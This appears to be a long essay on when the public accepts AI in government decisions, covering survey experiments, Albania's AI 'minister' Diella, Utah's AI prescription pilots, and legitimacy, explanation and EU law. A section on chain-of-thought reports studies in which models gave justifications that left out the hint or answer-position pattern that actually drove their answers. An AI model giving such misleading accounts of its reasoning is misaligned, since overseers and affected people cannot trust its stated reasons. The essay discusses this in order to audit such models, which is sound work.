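The evidence is mixed on whether people would rather let a machine decide a small refund than a prison sentence. In an earlier experiment by Chen and colleagues, 1,710 Americans read about a refund for a $2,500 camera with a smudged lens, a bail hearing, or a manslaughter sentence of between five and fifteen years. The fairness gap was 0.35 points for the refund, 0.41 for bail and 0.56 for the sentence. The gap grew with the stakes, as one would expect, but the differences between the three gaps were not statistically significant. With fewer than 600 people per story, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference of this size.

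Hermstrüwer and Langenbach review older studies, which had mixed results on whether people think algorithms are fairer than humans. Araujo and colleagues found that people thought algorithms were fairer for decisions with severe consequences, such as whether to bring criminal charges. Nagtegaal found that public employees thought humans were fairer for complex tasks that are hard to quantify, and algorithms were fairer for simple tasks.

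These findings are compatible if high stakes and the need for judgment have opposite effects. Someone with a lot to lose has more reason to fear an official's bias or bad mood, and so to prefer a machine. When a decision depends on blame or personal circumstances, people have more reason to want a human. The manslaughter case combined higher stakes with more judgment, so the two effects could have partly cancelled out. This explanation is speculative, and testing it would require varying stakes and judgment separately, for instance by comparing a huge tax bill set by a formula with a small fine that an official may waive for a good excuse.

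People's views of an algorithm also depend on the human alternative. University students in a study by Marcinkowski and colleagues thought an algorithm fairer than an admissions committee, which they considered more biased. In the master's case, by contrast, Henning and Langenbach's participants read a letter with an ordinary signature and generally rated an official higher than an algorithm. Officials scored worse in Hermstrüwer and Langenbach's experiment when the subject was policing, and Black respondents in the camera experiment similarly preferred a camera to white officers.

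### Attitudes to older machines

Most of these experiments took place between 2019 and 2022, before ChatGPT gave the public an AI system that could hold a conversation. A participant in 2020 who read about a computer conducting a hearing probably imagined something closer to an automated phone menu than to today's systems. Doubts about accuracy and thoroughness may have shrunk since then, though they may have grown among people who have caught a chatbot inventing facts.

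The low scores for citizens' influence are less likely to change as AI improves, because a better budget system would still leave voters without a say in the budget. The wind-farm experiment offers some support for this. People who trusted AI more tended to give higher ratings for fairness and approval, and this link was stronger when AI proposed the sites. Lünich and colleagues found no such difference for citizens' influence. This is a correlation, so it doesn't prove that increasing people's trust in AI would have the same effect. Repeating one of the old experiments word for word with new participants would be an inexpensive way to measure how far attitudes have changed.

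### Efficiency and the feeling of losing control

Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, asked instead how people view the whole government after it adopts AI. Their 1,201 British participants each read about tax administration, welfare benefits and bail. In one version officials did the work as they do now, and in another AI handled routine tasks and brought clear advantages. Three further versions described the same advantages but each added a drawback: the state would become unable to manage without AI, its decisions would be hard to challenge, or nobody could properly see how it had reached them.

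Reading about the benefits raised trust in government from 3.21 to 3.71 on a seven-point scale. It also strengthened the feeling that the country was losing control over important decisions, from 4.14 to 4.50. Reading about any of the drawbacks raised that feeling to about 5.4 and reduced trust below its level for officials. Between 66% and 71% of people who had read about a drawback wanted the state to use less AI.

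The researchers worry about "failure by success", in which a government adopts AI because it works, comes to depend on it, and loses public support once people realize what they have given up. Their experiment shows that reading a single paragraph can turn a gain in trust into a loss, though it can't show failure by success happening over time.

Some of the effects were almost built into the questions. One of the two trust questions asked whether the government makes "quick and good decisions", and participants had just read about the advantages of using AI. Someone who has just read that decisions are hard to challenge will naturally report less control. The experiment had no version in which human officials had the same faults. Many people find it hard to understand or overturn a human tax inspector's decision, and reminding them of that might have lowered their trust in government too.

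The drop in respondents' sense of control under the favorable description is more informative, because that text mentioned no drawback. An agency that measured only trust would have concluded that AI had simply improved its standing. It remains unknown what would restore that sense of control, because no version offered a remedy such as an appeal to a human official.

### Experience and information

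The political scientists Yotam Margalit and Shir Raviv ran a field experiment with more than 1,500 workers to test whether experiencing AI's decisions makes people more comfortable with AI in government. Working under an algorithmic boss did not change workers' support for using AI in public policy, but receiving information did.

This is a better test of experience than a vignette because the workers were actually subject to an algorithm's decisions, but it is a less direct test of attitudes to government because quitting a job is usually easier than avoiding the tax office. If the result holds more widely, people who use AI every day at work won't necessarily want it in courts or benefits offices. What they hear about those uses could matter more than their experience at work, and their sources may have their own interests, as the bail industry did in California.

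### Accepting a decision one opposed

A public decision is most at risk from the people it goes against. Political scientists call their willingness to accept it *losers' consent*. Fulay, Ravi and colleagues (2026) studied it in *AI and Collective Decisions* by having 181 Americans vote on a $30 minimum wage, on considering race and gender in hiring, and on strongly favoring domestic job applicants. After each vote, a website told participants that the decision had gone against them, whichever way they had voted.

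About half of the participants first spent up to 45 minutes talking to an AI interviewer about their lives and opinions. A language model used the interviews to predict how strongly each interviewee would support each proposal, but AI did not make these decisions. About half of all participants, including both interviewees and others, then saw a chart of the interviewees arranged by predicted support. They had to look at three profiles from different parts of the range, with recordings of the people describing their experiences.

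Seeing the chart and profiles raised trust in the process by 0.71 standard deviations and understanding of the decision by 0.77. Willingness to abide by it rose by 0.34, just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.06). Views on the policies themselves did not change detectably, so people seem to have trusted the process more while still disagreeing with the result.

The interview made people feel more heard but did not significantly raise their trust. It also weakened the effect of the chart, which raised interviewees' trust by only about 0.18 standard deviations. Fulay and colleagues suggest that interviewees felt more invested and so reacted worse to losing. If that is right, asking people for their views can make losing harder to accept unless they can see what difference their views made.

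The researchers had fixed the outcome in advance. To make the chart match it, they showed supporters of a proposal a selection of interviewees who were on average against it, and showed opponents a selection who were on average for it. In follow-up interviews, some participants suspected that the vote percentages weren't real. One of them felt reassured after hearing their own recording on the site, although the majority wasn't real.

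The deception was a sensible way to study losing, but it meant that sincere personal stories increased people's trust in a rigged vote. A dishonest government could also use such stories to gain trust. Some participants who never saw the chart asked for vote tallies instead, and a full count that they could check would have exposed the deception.

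## Two public tasks given to AI: procurement in Albania and prescriptions in Utah

People in the survey experiments judged imaginary decisions, but two governments have recently announced that AI would take on real public tasks. In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, named an AI system minister for public procurement, the buying of goods, services and building work with public money. The system doesn't appear to have decided any tenders. In 2026 Utah let AI systems renew prescriptions, and on 5 October a company announced that the state had approved a separate pilot in which the company's AI would issue new prescriptions for acne. Utah has published its rules and some early results.

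### The minister who can't take a bribe

The Albanian system is called Diella, from the word for "sun". It began in January 2025 as an assistant on e-Albania, the government's website for public services. The National Agency for Information Society built it with technology from Microsoft and OpenAI, according to *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción* (Pérez, 2026).

Rama presented Diella's promotion as a way to fight corruption. Albania ranked 80th of 180 countries in Transparency International's corruption index, and the mayor of Tirana, the capital, was in detention on suspicion of corruption over public contracts, Channels TV reported. Rama said Diella would be immune to bribes, intimidation and favoritism, and would make tenders "100 percent free from corruption", according to the Tirana Times (2025).

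Software can't be bribed and has no relatives to favor, but an official can still rig a tender before any bid arrives. Suppose someone writes the specifications for a hospital scanner so that only one supplier's model meets them. An impartial evaluator, human or machine, would then have to give that supplier the contract. Whoever configures the software could also bias it toward a bidder.

Diella was not in the cabinet of 16 ministers that the president approved on 15 September. DW's *Edi Rama wants you to trust Diella, Albania's AI minister* (2025) reports that the president's decree instead gave Rama responsibility for the "establishment and functioning of the virtual minister". The legal expert Sokol Hazizaj told DW that an AI minister has no basis in the constitution, because a minister must be a physical person who answers to citizens.

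The decree partly meets this objection, since a person is responsible for Diella. But it weakens the argument about corruption, because a system under Rama's control is only as independent of politics as he is. The opposition leader, Sali Berisha, who faces corruption accusations of his own, asked "Who will control Diella?" and promised to go to the Constitutional Court. The court doesn't appear to have ruled.

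On 18 September Rama gave Diella the floor in parliament. An avatar in traditional costume appeared on the screens and said in a synthetic voice that it was constitutional though not human. Lawmakers shouted and banged on their desks, and the right-wing opposition walked out. The opposition already disputed the result of the May election, so it was probably protesting against Rama at least as much as against AI. Artan Fuga, a professor of communications, told DW that Rama had used the avatar to distract from questions about his government's legitimacy. European Western Balkans (2025) similarly argued that AI oversight of tenders might be hopeful in a thriving democracy, but not where one party has captured nearly all the institutions.

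Much less is known about what the public thinks. DW says Albanians aren't sure Diella should have the power to decide, but it quotes experts and cites no poll.

### What Diella has done since

A month after the announcement, DW found that Diella was still answering simple questions on e-Albania and found no evidence that it made decisions. The government had released nothing about Diella's training data, its code or who supervised it. A company that lost a tender because of Diella would need some of this information to contest the result. For now, officials still award the contracts, so a losing company's dispute would be with them.

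More than a year later, the procurement system seems to be mostly a plan. The Media and Information Agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*, a government page, reproduces a 2026 speech in which Rama said the government was ready to start building it. Diella would gather a company's documents from more than 40 public registers, so businesses would no longer have to collect certificates. It would also oversee technical specifications, price ceilings and the evaluation of bids, which would cover the scanner example. But according to the page, humans will still make the decisions, so the government would be delegating much less than the title of minister suggested. Rama has since announced a second assistant, Gjoni, according to 24 Orë's *Prokurimet publike me asistent të ri virtual*.

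In the speech, Rama said that the share of procurement procedures without competition had fallen from 31% in 2012 to 2.4% in the previous year. Even if the figures are right, Diella can't have caused the fall, because work on its procurement system hadn't started.

Investigators are looking into alleged bid-rigging at the agency that built Diella, according to ABC Color's *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (2026). Sula (2026), in *Albanie : l'arnaque Diella, une IA pour cacher la corruption*, calls Diella a smokescreen for a scheme to divert public money. The investigation concerns people at the agency, not anything the AI did, and the allegations are unproven. It still illustrates the weakness in Rama's argument, because even an incorruptible AI minister would depend on the people who build and maintain it.

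### Utah begins with renewals

Utah's legislature created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in 2024. According to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*, it can waive a state rule for one company for up to 12 months, with up to two one-year extensions, but only if the agency that regulates the industry also signs.

The Utah office's first prescribing agreement was with Doctronic, whose AI renews existing prescriptions for about 190 drugs, including psychiatric medications and birth control. The AI may not start a new drug, change a dose or handle controlled substances. Physician review decreases over three phases. In the first, a physician must approve each renewal before it goes to a pharmacy. In the second, a physician reviews each renewal soon afterward, and in the third, physicians check a random sample. Doctronic could originally apply to leave the first phase after 250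 prescriptions in total. The office later required 250 for each group of drugs, which makes sense because a good record with blood-pressure pills is little evidence about antidepressants.

In a letter of 20 April 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it had learned of the agreement only once the system was live, and asked for its immediate suspension. The board argued that every refill requires a new clinical judgment and that patients who go without one may stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

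Officials refused the next day. In the Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), they answered that a physician was still reviewing every renewal and that the board's role was advisory. But the protest later led them to form a working group with the board, whose doctors now see new proposals before the state approves them.

Doctors and health experts elsewhere disagreed too. John Whyte, who heads the American Medical Association, told Fortune (2026) that physicians must remain responsible for clinical decisions. Michelle Mello, a health-law professor at Stanford, thinks the pilot deserves analysis rather than outright dismissal. In *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals*, she notes that renewals add unpaid work to doctors' heavy administrative load and that many prescriptions for chronic conditions change little over time.

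### What the renewal results show

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports the first five months of data. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. It referred the other 28% to a physician, who agreed with the referral 69% of the time and otherwise thought the AI was too cautious. Together, these figures mean the first physician to review a case agreed with the AI about 85% of the time.

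Doctronic also reported that 97% of recommended renewals were considered appropriate by either a first or a second physician. But the second physician reviewed only renewals that the first had questioned, so the second review could only raise the approval rate.

The sample was small, and the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, though the state has begun an independent review. They also judged each renewal on information the AI had gathered, so they could easily miss a problem it hadn't asked about. In May the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy considered whether to require access to patients' existing health records (*Policy Memorandum*, 2026). State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides that officials prepared for the medical board, lists better record requirements among the changes to the pilot and reports that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as with each other.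 That is encouraging, but it shows that the AI decides much as these doctors do, not that patients are any healthier.

After about three months, nobody had reported a serious safety incident to the state, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. The office said it had no robust evidence of benefits yet. The lack of reports is only mildly reassuring, because the medical board was worried about renewals of drugs that no longer suit the patient, and a patient who gets the renewal they asked for may never suspect a mistake.

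The evidence of what patients think is anecdotal. Feedback to the office mentioned round-the-clock service and help in several languages, and one of Doctronic's chief executives told Fierce Healthcare that repeat use was "off the charts". These patients chose the service, and anyone who distrusts it can still ask a doctor. Their repeat use is decent evidence that they accept it, but little evidence of what everyone else thinks. The office's director, Zach Boyd, said the state takes no position on "whether people should like this business", as quoted in The Salt Lake Tribune (2026).

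### From renewals to new prescriptions

The AI in the acne pilot decides more, because it assesses the patient and chooses the treatment. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) reports that the operator, Nolla Health, charges from $4.99 a month. The AI can prescribe only treatments applied to the skin, such as tretinoin, clindamycin and azelaic acid. It must turn away or refer minors, people with severe acne and anyone who is pregnant or breastfeeding.

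A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. For patients 101 to 500, a physician reviews prescriptions afterward, and after that checks a weekly sample. According to the state's published answers, however, two physicians approve each prescription at first, and monthly audits cover at least 10% at the end. To advance, the AI must agree with physicians at least 95% of the time and never miss a "hard stop", a condition such as pregnancy that requires it to hand over the case. Nolla's pilot has no published results yet.

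Each prescription carries a licensed physician's name, even in the last stage, when that physician will not have read most of them. Nolla must have insurance or cover the risk itself, and the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) bars it from disclaiming liability for physical harm in its terms of service. An injured patient therefore knows whom to sue but may not know who will be held liable. In Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*, Mello said of the renewals pilot that courts have not worked out whether the company bears the responsibility a prescribing doctor normally would.

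A patient who disagrees with the AI can ask for a free consultation with a physician at any hour. If a patient suffers a severe adverse event, the company must report it within 24 hours and go back to having physicians review every prescription. The state can end the agreement at any time and for any reason, which restores the old rule. Houston, by contrast, was still settling lawsuits with its camera contractor more than a year after residents voted to remove the cameras.

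### Announcing the whole task or widening it in stages

Utah's stages are likely to catch common errors but not rare ones. Suppose the AI makes a serious mistake in one prescription out of 200, each patient gets one prescription, and physicians recognize every mistake they see. The chance of no mistake in the first 100 patients is 0.995 to the power of 100, or about 61%. Over 500 patients it falls to about 8%. If the mistake happens only once in 1,000 prescriptions, the chance is about 90% over 100 patients and 61% over 500, so the AI would probably reach the last stage before anyone saw one. If physicians then check 10% of prescriptions, they will miss nine out of ten mistakes, and the state will depend on patients and pharmacists to notice those.

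The standard for moving on also varies between companies. Legion Health, which has another renewals pilot, must exceed 98% agreement over its first 250 requests and 99% over the next 1,000, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy. Doctronic's 91% would fall below both thresholds, although the two companies may not measure agreement the same way.

Mello warned that after approving one use of AI, people can soon end up with far more of it than they had envisioned. Utah went from prescription renewals to new prescriptions within a year, and at one point the office had about 40 more proposals to evaluate. The renewal results published by then measured the AI's agreement with physicians, so the state expanded AI's role before it could show that AI renewals had helped patients.

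Even so, because Utah proceeded in stages, critics could point to specific problems, such as missing health records or unclear liability, while physicians were still checking every case. The state changed its requirements on both. In Albania, Rama announced the end point first. His critics had no decisions to examine, so they argued about the constitution and about him. If Diella does start evaluating bids, many Albanians will already have decided whether they support it.

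Staging can't explain the whole difference, because Utah also picked a much easier task. A patient chooses to use the AI and usually gets the cream they wanted, whereas every tender has losers, who may have a lot of money at stake and good reason to suspect the government. Albania could still introduce Diella in stages. It could first run the system on tenders that officials have already decided and publish the cases where the results differ, so that bidders could see how it evaluates bids before its decisions affect them.

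## Which conditions of acceptance carry over to advanced AI

Utah and Albania have only begun to give AI public tasks, but people have lived with some older machines for a century. The table compares four of them on six conditions that might make people willing to accept a machine's decisions.

| Condition | Traffic signals | Traffic cameras | American trading halts | Risk scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
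| The rule is public beforehand | Yes, though few people know the timings | Yes, apart from how much speeding the operator tolerates | Yes, to the percentage point | Some formulas are public, others secret |
| Those affected can check its application | Yes, by watching | Partly, from a photograph that arrives later | Yes, from the published index | Often only the inputs |
| It treats like cases alike | Yes, for drivers in the same lane | Yes, for cars passing the same camera | Yes | Disputed |
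| The operator gains nothing from adverse decisions | Yes | Often no | Yes | Mostly, though a score can shield a judge from blame |
| Errors are cheap or open to appeal | Usually cheap | Appeals exist but take effort | Usually cheap, because most halts are short | Costly and hard to appeal |
| An accountable body authorised it and can withdraw it | Yes | Yes, though contracts can delay withdrawal | Yes | Yes |

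Traffic signals and American trading halts meet nearly all the conditions and face little opposition. Speed cameras and risk scores fail several, and people have fought over both for years. But some conditions don't distinguish the accepted systems from the contested ones. A speed limit is at least as public as the timing of a signal, so publishing the rule is not enough to win acceptance. Approval by an accountable body isn't enough either, since elected governments approved cameras and risk scores too.

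The harm done by a mistake separates the cases best. A needless red light delays a driver by half a minute, while a wrong fine makes someone lose money or an afternoon at a hearing, and a wrong risk score can help put someone in jail. The operator's gain also matters for cameras, but it can't be the whole explanation, because courts don't profit from risk scores.

Comparing versions of the same machine is more informative, because fewer other things differ. China's trading halts were as public as America's and led to no fines, but they could close the market for the day, and the regulator dropped them within a week. After Britain stopped local partnerships from profiting from cameras, newspapers still called the cameras cash cows. South Korea's sidecar seems to meet all six conditions, yet it annoys investors, who can't see what it achieves. So even all six conditions together are probably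 not enough to secure public acceptance.

Evidence that a machine works doesn't distinguish the machines the public accepted from the ones it rejected. Toronto's traffic cameras cut speeding sharply and Houston's did little for safety overall, but both cities lost them. The SEC found no conclusive evidence that trading halts calm markets, yet nobody wrote to the agency to object to them. One likely reason is that drivers see the fines but not the crashes that cameras prevent. Another is that many opponents were asking who got the money, which a study of speeds doesn't address.

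The four cases differ in so many ways that they can suggest causes but can't prove them. Both contested machines single out a person and imply past or future wrongdoing, while both uncontested ones stop everybody at once. That difference could explain the opposition just as well as the harm done by mistakes, and none of the four cases has one factor without the other. Signals have also had a hundred years to become familiar. Anyone filling in such a table already knows which machines were unpopular and may be tempted to rate them lower.

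### Two jobs in a benefits office

Suppose a government pays a housing benefit, and claimants must report a change in income within 30 days unless they have a good reason for being late. One AI decides appeals. It reads the file of a claimant who reported on day 44 after a stay in hospital, asks some questions, and rules on whether the hospital stay was a good reason. Another AI drafts the rules, including how long the deadline is, what a late claimant loses, and whether illness counts as an excuse.

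*Regulating by Robot* (Coglianese and Lehr, 2017) calls these jobs "adjudicating by algorithm" and "rulemaking by robot". Its everyday example of the second is the traffic signal system in Los Angeles. The color of a light is the rule for drivers, and no official can really explain why the software changes a particular light when it does.

*Adjudicating by Algorithm, Regulating by Robot* (Coglianese and Lehr, 2017) argues that American law can already accommodate algorithms that decide individual cases and make regulations. Courts forbid the government to hand lawmaking power to private parties, mainly because those parties have interests of their own, which an algorithm does not. Courts also want the legislature to supply an "intelligible principle" when it delegates power, and a machine-learning system can't run until officials give it a goal in mathematical form. For due process, judges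 weigh how often a procedure gets things wrong, what the person stands to lose, and what the procedure costs the government. An algorithm can reduce the errors and the cost without changing what the person stands to lose.

This was a good argument about the systems of 2017, which made predictions such as which gas pipeline would leak. It fits the appeals AI less well. An agency instructs a language model in ordinary words, so officials no longer have to work out exactly what they want in order to express it mathematically. The claim that algorithms have no interests is also less reliable for a model that may have picked up unintended aims in training.

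Using AI to draft regulations goes further than Coglianese and Lehr imagined. They said that algorithms can't make the value choices in a rule. In their example, a workplace-safety agency would simulate how employers respond to several possible regulations. Officials would write the options and define the goal, and the software would pick the option that best met that goal. A current language model can also write the options and suggest the goal.

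A system can be lawful and still be unacceptable to the public, as Ontario's speed cameras showed. In *Assessing Automated Administration*, Coglianese and Lai advise officials planning to use AI to prepare for public as well as legal controversy.

### What can replace a published rule

The philosopher Lazar (2022) argues in *Legitimacy, Authority, and the Political Value of Explanations* that people who govern must follow clear rules that the public knows in advance. A reasonably competent citizen must also be able to tell whether those who govern have a right to their power and are using it properly. Lazar calls this the *publicity requirement*. It tests whether authority is justified, not whether people see it as legitimate.

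Lazar's example is Australia's "Robodebt" system, which sent thousands of people notices to repay benefits. It averaged a person's yearly income over the year's 26 fortnights. Someone who earned A$26,000 in six months of work and claimed benefits for the other six would therefore appear to have earned A$1,000 a fortnight while on benefits, and to owe money back. The software applied this rule consistently, but the government had no right to use it. Once the rule became public, anyone could see what was wrong with it because it was simple enough to state in one sentence.

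The agency can't publish such a sentence for the appeals AI. In *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, the legal scholar Abiri (2026) proposes substitutes for full explanations when a system can't give one for every decision. The agency would publish stable principles stating what the system is for and what it will not do, send short letters giving reasons, log every change, and offer a second review. Abiri also proposes that public bodies adopt the principles with help from representative panels of citizens, and that auditors be allowed to check the model's instructions against the published text.

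A claimant can learn from written principles that illness counts as an excuse and forgetting doesn't, but not whether a three-day hospital stay excuses a two-week delay, and two models could interpret the same text differently. Lazar called the constitution Anthropic published for its model Claude a step forward, but similarly complained that outsiders can't see how the model applies it. Publishing rulings with the names removed would help more, because claimants could look up how other cases involving hospital stays were decided.

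Change logs matter more for a model than for a statute, because a new version of a model can decide cases differently even when its written principles stay the same. An auditor could detect this by running each new version on a fixed set of old appeals and publishing how many results changed.

All these substitutes can become empty formalities. Abiri cites an experiment in China in which respondents thought policies, even online censorship, were more legitimate when they followed legal forms, although signs of fair treatment had a larger effect. Abiri takes this as evidence that legal form helps, but also warns of "legitimacy-washing". The experiment seems to support the warning at least as strongly, because legal forms made policies seem more legitimate even without independent courts or guaranteed rights behind them.

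The drafting AI meets this condition much more easily because it produces a rule, and everyone can read the 30-day deadline before it binds anyone. The draft doesn't show which alternatives the AI considered or why it dropped them, so the agency would need to publish that too.

### Whether the stated reasons are the real ones

A language model can write out its reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before it answers. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) collects evidence that this reasoning often leaves out what produced the answer. A letter based on it could therefore look like what the claimant needs but omit the real basis for the decision.

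In one experiment, researchers arranged the examples in a prompt so that the right answer was always in the same position, such as B. The models then often chose B even when it was wrong, and justified the choice without mentioning the pattern. In another, researchers included an answer in the prompt as a hint. Models usually adopted it, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint only about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. A third model, asked how it had added 36 and 59, described the standard method of carrying the one. An analysis of its internal workings showed that it had partly used something more like a memorized table of rough sums.

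These models are old now, and Barez and colleagues pass on a warning that tests with hints can exaggerate the problem. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reports evidence that written reasoning tends to be accurate when the model needs it to get the task right, but that models sometimes keep writing reasoning long after reaching an answer. A model probably needs the written steps to work out twelve months of overlapping benefits, but it may not need them to decide whether a hospital stay is a good excuse. The reasons it gives would then be least reliable in the appeals that depend most on judgment.

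Human officials also give reasons that aren't their real ones, and some judges seem to cite risk scores to justify decisions they already favor. With a model, an auditor can at least change the factor that it called decisive and run the case again, which nobody can do with a judge. *Position* (2026), which argues for training models to be consistent with themselves, describes this check. Suppose the letter says the appeal was refused because the claimant could have phoned from hospital, and an auditor edits the file so that the ward had no phones. If the model still refuses the appeal, the claimant's access to a phone was not decisive, though it may have been one of two reasons that were each enough.

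The same method can test for discrimination by changing a detail that shouldn't matter, such as the claimant's name. Lazar recommends such comparisons but warns that they miss a lot of discrimination, because an address or a school can stand in for race. Claimants can't run any of these checks themselves, so an outside body needs access to the exact version of the model that made the decision.

Coglianese (2021), in *Administrative Law in the Automated State*, thinks an agency can justify using an algorithm without explaining in detail how it works. An official who fines a food company for storing food too warm has to show that the thermometer is accurate, but not explain how it works. Similarly, an agency could describe an algorithm's purpose and show that it meets its goal at least as well as the existing process. Coglianese and Lehr (2018), in *Transparency and Algorithmic Governance*,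 likewise argue that explaining an algorithm's purpose, design and basic functioning can satisfy demands for transparency.

The comparison with a thermometer works for the part of the job that has a right answer, such as how much benefit a person with a given income should get. Anyone can check a thermometer against melting ice, but there is no similar way to check a ruling on whether someone's excuse is good. The agency could only compare the AI's rulings with those of officials, and even a high rate of agreement would include cases where both were wrong.

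In *The Threat of Algocracy*, the philosopher Danaher demands more than either Coglianese or Lazar. "Algocracy" is government organized around algorithms. Danaher argues that public decisions are legitimate only if people can take part in them and understand them. In Danaher's view, growing reliance on algorithms leaves less room for both and so threatens legitimacy, even if the decisions get better. Danaher gives the example of an Amazon warehouse where software puts each item wherever there is space. Workers know that this saves room, but they can't find anything without the software.

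Danaher argues that citizens must be able to examine and criticize the factors a public system uses, not just know its general purpose. Lazar agrees that citizens need more than good results, but holds that officials owe explanations mainly to the political community. In his view, these explanations should usually be about the system as a whole and needn't cover every technical detail.

Danaher's first premise looks wrong as a claim about what people accept, since drivers put up with adaptive signals that none of them understand. If it is read as a claim about what people ought to accept, it is much stronger for the claimant in hospital than for a driver who waits ten extra seconds. Lazar's kind of explanation suits the drafting AI well, because a rule affects everybody and the public can debate it as a whole. But an account of how the system generally works is of little use to the claimant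 on day 44, who needs the reason for one decision.

### Equal treatment, motives and mistakes

One model could treat similar cases more consistently than a hundred tired officials, but it could also respond to things they would ignore, such as how well a claimant writes. Lazar asks for evidence that small changes in the input don't flip the result. An auditor could test this by submitting the same facts in fluent prose and in broken sentences and counting how often the rulings differ. Consistency can also be dangerous, as Robodebt illustrates, because a single model can make the same mistake in every similar case. Officials make different mistakes, so some claimants escape them.

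For the drafting AI, consistency depends mostly on where it sets a rule's cutoffs. Even if every official applied a 30-day deadline identically, it would still hurt people who are ill the most. The agency can check for this before adopting the rule by running the draft on last year's claims and seeing who would have lost money.

The government saves money whenever a benefits appeal fails, even though the AI deciding the appeal doesn't get a share. An agency that can choose among several versions of a model may be tempted to pick the strictest, and it could do so without telling anyone to be strict. The safest arrangement is for a tribunal outside the benefits department to choose and run the model. The model's developer should get a flat fee, for the same reason that traffic camera contractors shouldn't get a share of each ticket.

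Politicians could also use the drafting AI to make their own choices look neutral. A minister who wants to cut benefits could ask for twenty drafts, pick the harshest, and present it as the recommendation of a neutral machine. Publishing all twenty drafts would make that harder.

Claimants would care whether mistakes get corrected on appeal, but the balancing test that Coglianese and Lehr rely on leaves this out unless the court counts only errors that survive an appeal. Suppose officials decide 100,000 cases a year and get 10% wrong, and appeals correct half of those errors. That leaves 5,000 people with a wrong result. If an AI gets only 6% wrong, but its decisions are so hard for claimants to challenge that appeals correct just a fifth of the errors, 4,800 people are left with a wrong result. These figures are invented, but they show how a large gain in accuracy can almost disappear when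 appeals correct few errors.

A mistake in a rule hurts thousands of households, while a mistake in a single appeal hurts one and may go unnoticed by anyone else. Legislators and charities have a chance to spot a bad rule before it takes effect. After that, it is harder to undo than a bad ruling, because a claimant can appeal against a ruling but usually can't get a rule changed without a court or a legislature.

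### Human review and explanation in European law

European law has limited fully automated decisions since a 1995 data-protection directive, which Danaher discusses. The General Data Protection Regulation replaced the directive on 25 May 2018. Its Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. The article makes exceptions for contracts, explicit consent, and national or EU laws that include suitable safeguards. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. Other articles entitle people to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

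Two rulings by the EU's Court of Justice have strengthened these rights. On 7 December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the court held that calculating a score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws heavily on it. That makes it harder for a public agency to avoid the rule by having an official sign whatever the software recommends. On 27 February 2025, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the court held that a company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, in terms the person can understand. Providing a complex formula isn't enough, but explaining how different data would have changed the result may help.

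The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, adds duties for systems it classes as high-risk, including those that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for essential benefits. Article 14 requires these systems to be designed so that people can oversee and override them. Article 86 entitles a person significantly affected by a decision to a clear explanation of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision. Both articles were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the high-risk duties for systems like these, to December 2027 at the latest.

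These laws cover the appeals AI but largely exclude the drafting AI, because it doesn't decide individual cases and drafting legislation is not on the act's list of high-risk uses. A claimant could therefore demand an explanation of a ruling, but not of the drafting AI's part in writing the rule behind it. Protection against a bad rule has to come from the legislature and the ordinary courts.

Danaher doubts that human review can solve the problem. Reviewers may not be able to follow what the algorithm did, and if only a few experts can, the public depends on those experts instead. Danaher also mentions chess teams that paired people with computers, where strong players sometimes did worse because they second-guessed the machine.

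These objections are serious for a prediction based on thousands of variables, but less so for the appeals AI. A reviewer doesn't need to understand the model to judge whether the claimant had a good reason. The reviewer can ignore the AI's ruling, read the file, phone the claimant and decide the case again. That works as long as the agency still employs people who can do this and they don't see the AI's answer first and simply agree with it.

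### Keeping the power to withdraw

Lazar argues that people have the right to govern others only because those others authorised them, and that the authorisation must be public. Lazar imagines a town that uses a computer to pick 100 residents at random as litter constables, tells only those residents, and keeps no record. The next day a constable orders someone to pick up litter but can't prove they have the right to give the order. Lazar concludes that the town tried to give its constables authority and failed.

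For the benefits office, this means keeping a record that traces each ruling back through the version of the model, the instructions and the official who approved them to the law that allowed it. If a developer updates the model without asking, later rulings can't be traced back this way. The public seems to care about accountability too. In *Public Acceptance of Various Ways to Use and Treat AI*, Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) had 589 Americans judge a selection from 100 uses of AI. Their ratings of five qualities, including reduced accountability, together predicted very accurately how acceptable a use seemed. The same people rated both the qualities and the acceptability, so the result doesn't show which caused which.

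A legal power to withdraw an AI system is of little use if nobody can do the work afterwards. Some automated systems need no staff to replace them. When a traffic signal fails, drivers can treat the junction as a four-way stop, and when a regulator scrapped a trading halt, the market stayed open. But if an AI that decides appeals is switched off, officials have to decide them instead. An agency that receives 100,000 appeals a year needs 200 officials if each can decide 500. If it has kept only 20, they could decide 10,000 in the first year, and the minister would hardly dare to withdraw the AI because 90,000 claimants would be left waiting.

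Officials may also lose the ability to notice when something has gone wrong. *The Automated Administrative State* (Calo and Citron, 2021) describes litigation in which an agency and its partners admitted in court that they had missed errors in their own system that the plaintiffs had found. In many instances, they lacked the expertise to find such errors. Calo and Citron point out that this is awkward because the usual justification for giving agencies so much power is that they have expertise legislatures lack.

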